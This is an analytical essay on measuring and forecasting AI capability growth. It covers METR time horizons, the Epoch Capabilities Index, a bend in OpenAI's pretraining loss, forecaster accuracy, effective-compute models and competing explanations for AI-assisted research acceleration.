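Progress on tasks that need judgement is harder to put on a trend line. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A growth rate can't be calculated from these two verbal grades.

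### An index above trend and a bend in the loss curve

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that month. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a week later. One or two models above a trend line are weak evidence that the rate of progress has changed, especially when scores already vary around the line.

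A higher index score also doesn't guarantee proportionally better work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had nearly equal index scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, which was 17 points below Fable 5.2.

The other departure is in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as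 fast.

If these are natural logarithms, the perplexity itself had a progress constant of 45 years before the break and 6.4 years after it. The 45-year value is the same as Lienhard's for mechanical clocks, even though AI time horizons were growing more than threefold a year over much of the same period.

The size of the acceleration depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a later METR note, gives a range of four to ten times and adds that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a matching break. METR suggests the mismatch arises because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning before an answer. Gains in that skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have differed in their balance of the two.

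Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a related reason in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*: loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code. Techkoll reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved results on measures such as the ECI but barely changed loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. The two companies used different text, so their losses can't be compared directly.

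The acceleration may also be OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated improvements at once. Two and a half years of normal progress arriving in six months would look like a fivefold acceleration, or more when compared with the stalled years. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, extrapolating the new slope would be a mistake, because OpenAI could release those accumulated improvements only once.

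### Forecasters and trend lines

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records on other questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July.

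Some forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, close to the two hours on the trend line through the 2024 models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while METR later estimated about two times at Anthropic.

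Cotra's forecasts show that even a precise question can be hard to score. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours instead because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After Opus 4.6 appeared in February, Cotra abandoned that forecast and guessed over 100 hours.

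At 3.6 months per doubling, the 27 hours measured in November would become about 35 by the end of December, which is within the January range. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the old tasks, the same rate gives 96 hours, almost exactly the revised guess, so which forecast was better depends on which tasks are used.

There isn't enough evidence to rank trend lines above experts. Todd compared groups of people, whereas the time-horizon lines forecast a different quantity. The long-run line and most of the forecasters were wrong in the same direction, and a forecaster who had trusted the recent trend would have done better than either. These misses aren't independent, because one acceleration affects every forecast that left it out. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note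 that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check whether forecasters' probabilities are reliable.

The miss mainly shows that the original error bars were too narrow, and it doesn't prove that extrapolation fails in general. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. If time horizons followed the same pattern and moved as a random walk, with independent yearly shocks that accumulate, six years of data would give a standard deviation of 1.39 in the logarithm of a forecast 20 months ahead. The two-standard-deviation range would run from half an hour to about 120 hours, and the 27-hour result would be an ordinary miss, only 0.9 standard deviations above the long-run line. Farmer and Lafond's rule came from product costs, so applying it to AI tasks is speculative.

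Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, that nobody can say whether AI ability itself accelerated without a scale of equal units. The loss data illustrate the problem because they bend in early 2026, while the capability indices don't.

### From a curve to its causes

Unlike a fitted curve, whose only input is the date, a causal model of AI progress starts from inputs that researchers can measure separately, such as spending on chips. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, use three:

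- computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year
- investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year
- better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year

Multiplying these growth rates gives about 11-fold annual growth in "effective compute", which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. They consider this conservative because some estimates for algorithmic progress alone are as high as sixfold a year.

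The rate at which effective compute translates into ability isn't known. If the time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute, the 207-day doubling time implies a power of about 0.5 and the 3.6-month doubling time implies 0.95. So steady growth in these three inputs can't by itself explain the acceleration. Either one of them sped up, or a given increase in effective compute now produces a larger gain.

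AI's own contribution to research could explain an acceleration, because it creates a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI does more research work, more research work increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. A simple version in symbols is

growth rate of A ∝ Lᵃ · K¹⁻ᵃ · A⁻ᵝ

where A is the quality of AI software, L is research labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, a is the weight of labour in research, and β is how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A. With K fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to A to the power a − β.

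Progress accelerates if a is larger than β. With a = 0.5 and β = 0.3, a tenfold improvement in software raises the growth rate by 58%. With β = 0.7, it lowers the growth rate by 37%. The first case, with p = 1.2, is the superexponential power curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted to computing. Unlike p, a and β describe research, so they can be tested with evidence from outside the curve.

Davidson thinks recent progress strengthens the first stage of the loop most. A roughly twofold speed-up from extra AI labour also counts against the strongest claims that scarce computing power would hold back research. But it doesn't rule out that limit later, and some useful algorithms may only emerge in larger training runs.

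The AI Futures Project built a feedback of this kind into the forecasting model behind its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The forecasters gave about equal weight to an exponential and a superexponential curve for time horizons, then sped up both to account for AI's help with research. In the superexponential version, each doubling took about 10% less time than the one before.

The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before largely determines the forecast, which depends very little on data about AI's current ability. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together fit into 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Growing from 15 minutes to ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, takes 37 months. Starting from 15 seconds instead would take 41 months. With a constant doubling time, the same 60-fold difference would add more than two years.

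Critics also objected that the forecasters had fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes with no uncertainty, and that different superexponential curves could fit the record closely and then diverge. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while another gave a horizon of a few months. METR had found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The AI Futures Project's later model ties horizons to effective compute, but its result still depends heavily on how much easier or harder each doubling becomes.

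Later doublings of the time horizon might be easier. Cotra points out that people can split a month-long software project into parts far more easily than an hour of debugging. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them among many copies. Cotra doubts this would work fully, because dividing a project well requires someone who understands all of it. The time horizon would also be a weaker measure if a year-long project were little more than many shorter ones.

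Early results fell short of the superexponential curve. In a LessWrong thread begun by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, readers noted in August 2025 that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the leading models reached four hours in about the autumn of 2026, eight to ten months late. Yet by November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that AI's speedup of research was several months ahead of the scenario. That judgment concerns a different part of the forecast, so it doesn't offset the curve's error.

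### If computing power grew more slowly

A causal model can also estimate what would happen if an input stopped growing. The next table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and assumes the horizon stays proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.95. In the second row, spending on hardware levels off. In the third, algorithms also improve at half their usual logarithmic rate, because researchers have less computing power for experiments than if spending had kept growing.

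| Effective compute per year | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-fold | 3.6 months | 9 months | 4 years |
| 4.5-fold | 5.8 months | 15 months | 6.4 years |
| 2.6-fold | 9.1 months | 24 months | 10 years |

The delay is modest for a nearby milestone but long for a distant one. This result depends on an uncertain link between algorithms and experiments. It also leaves out AI's growing contribution to research, which could offset part of the slowdown.

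A slowdown could come even if total spending kept rising. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth in horizons at about tenfold a year and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. In a hypothetical case where reinforcement learning uses 2% of the total and grows 20-fold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share reaches 10% after one year and 50% after two. After that, it can hardly grow faster than the total. The 3.6-month doubling time is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

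### What drives the recent rise

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes the strongest case for AI-assisted research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

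nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a continuing LessWrong thread, offered a different explanation after METR's report. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were much weaker.

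Model size may have contributed too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's plot of Anthropic's models and found that the points also fit a jump at the company's Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the one before the jump. Unlike the steeper slope, the jump is a one-time gain in ability. dprkay still expected Anthropic's own use of Mythos to speed up progress somewhat, so AI's contribution is smaller on this reading but not zero.

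Code output is an uncertain guide to research speed. Kwa considers a team that spends half its time coding and half on other work, and needs both in fixed proportion. If AI made coding instant, people could spend all their time on the other work, so the team's output, including code, could at most double. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. So either the proportions aren't fixed, or much of the extra code adds little to research. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with this modelling.

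Google DeepMind has given two explanations for its recent AI progress. In October 2026, the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview reported by The News International in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

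The two statements could both be true if AI's contribution grew quickly or mattered more for later models. Neither shows how fast the same researchers would have progressed with the same computing power but no AI. A company could measure this directly by giving some teams less AI assistance and comparing their progress, although slowing those teams would set the company back significantly.

Future ECI scores may also help show what caused the speedup. If reinforcement learning caused a one-time speedup, each company's scores should continue along a steeper but straight line. If AI-assisted research is the main cause and the feedback is strong, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve. A few months of scores aren't enough to distinguish the two, and a limit on computing power could keep the line straight even if AI were doing most of the research.
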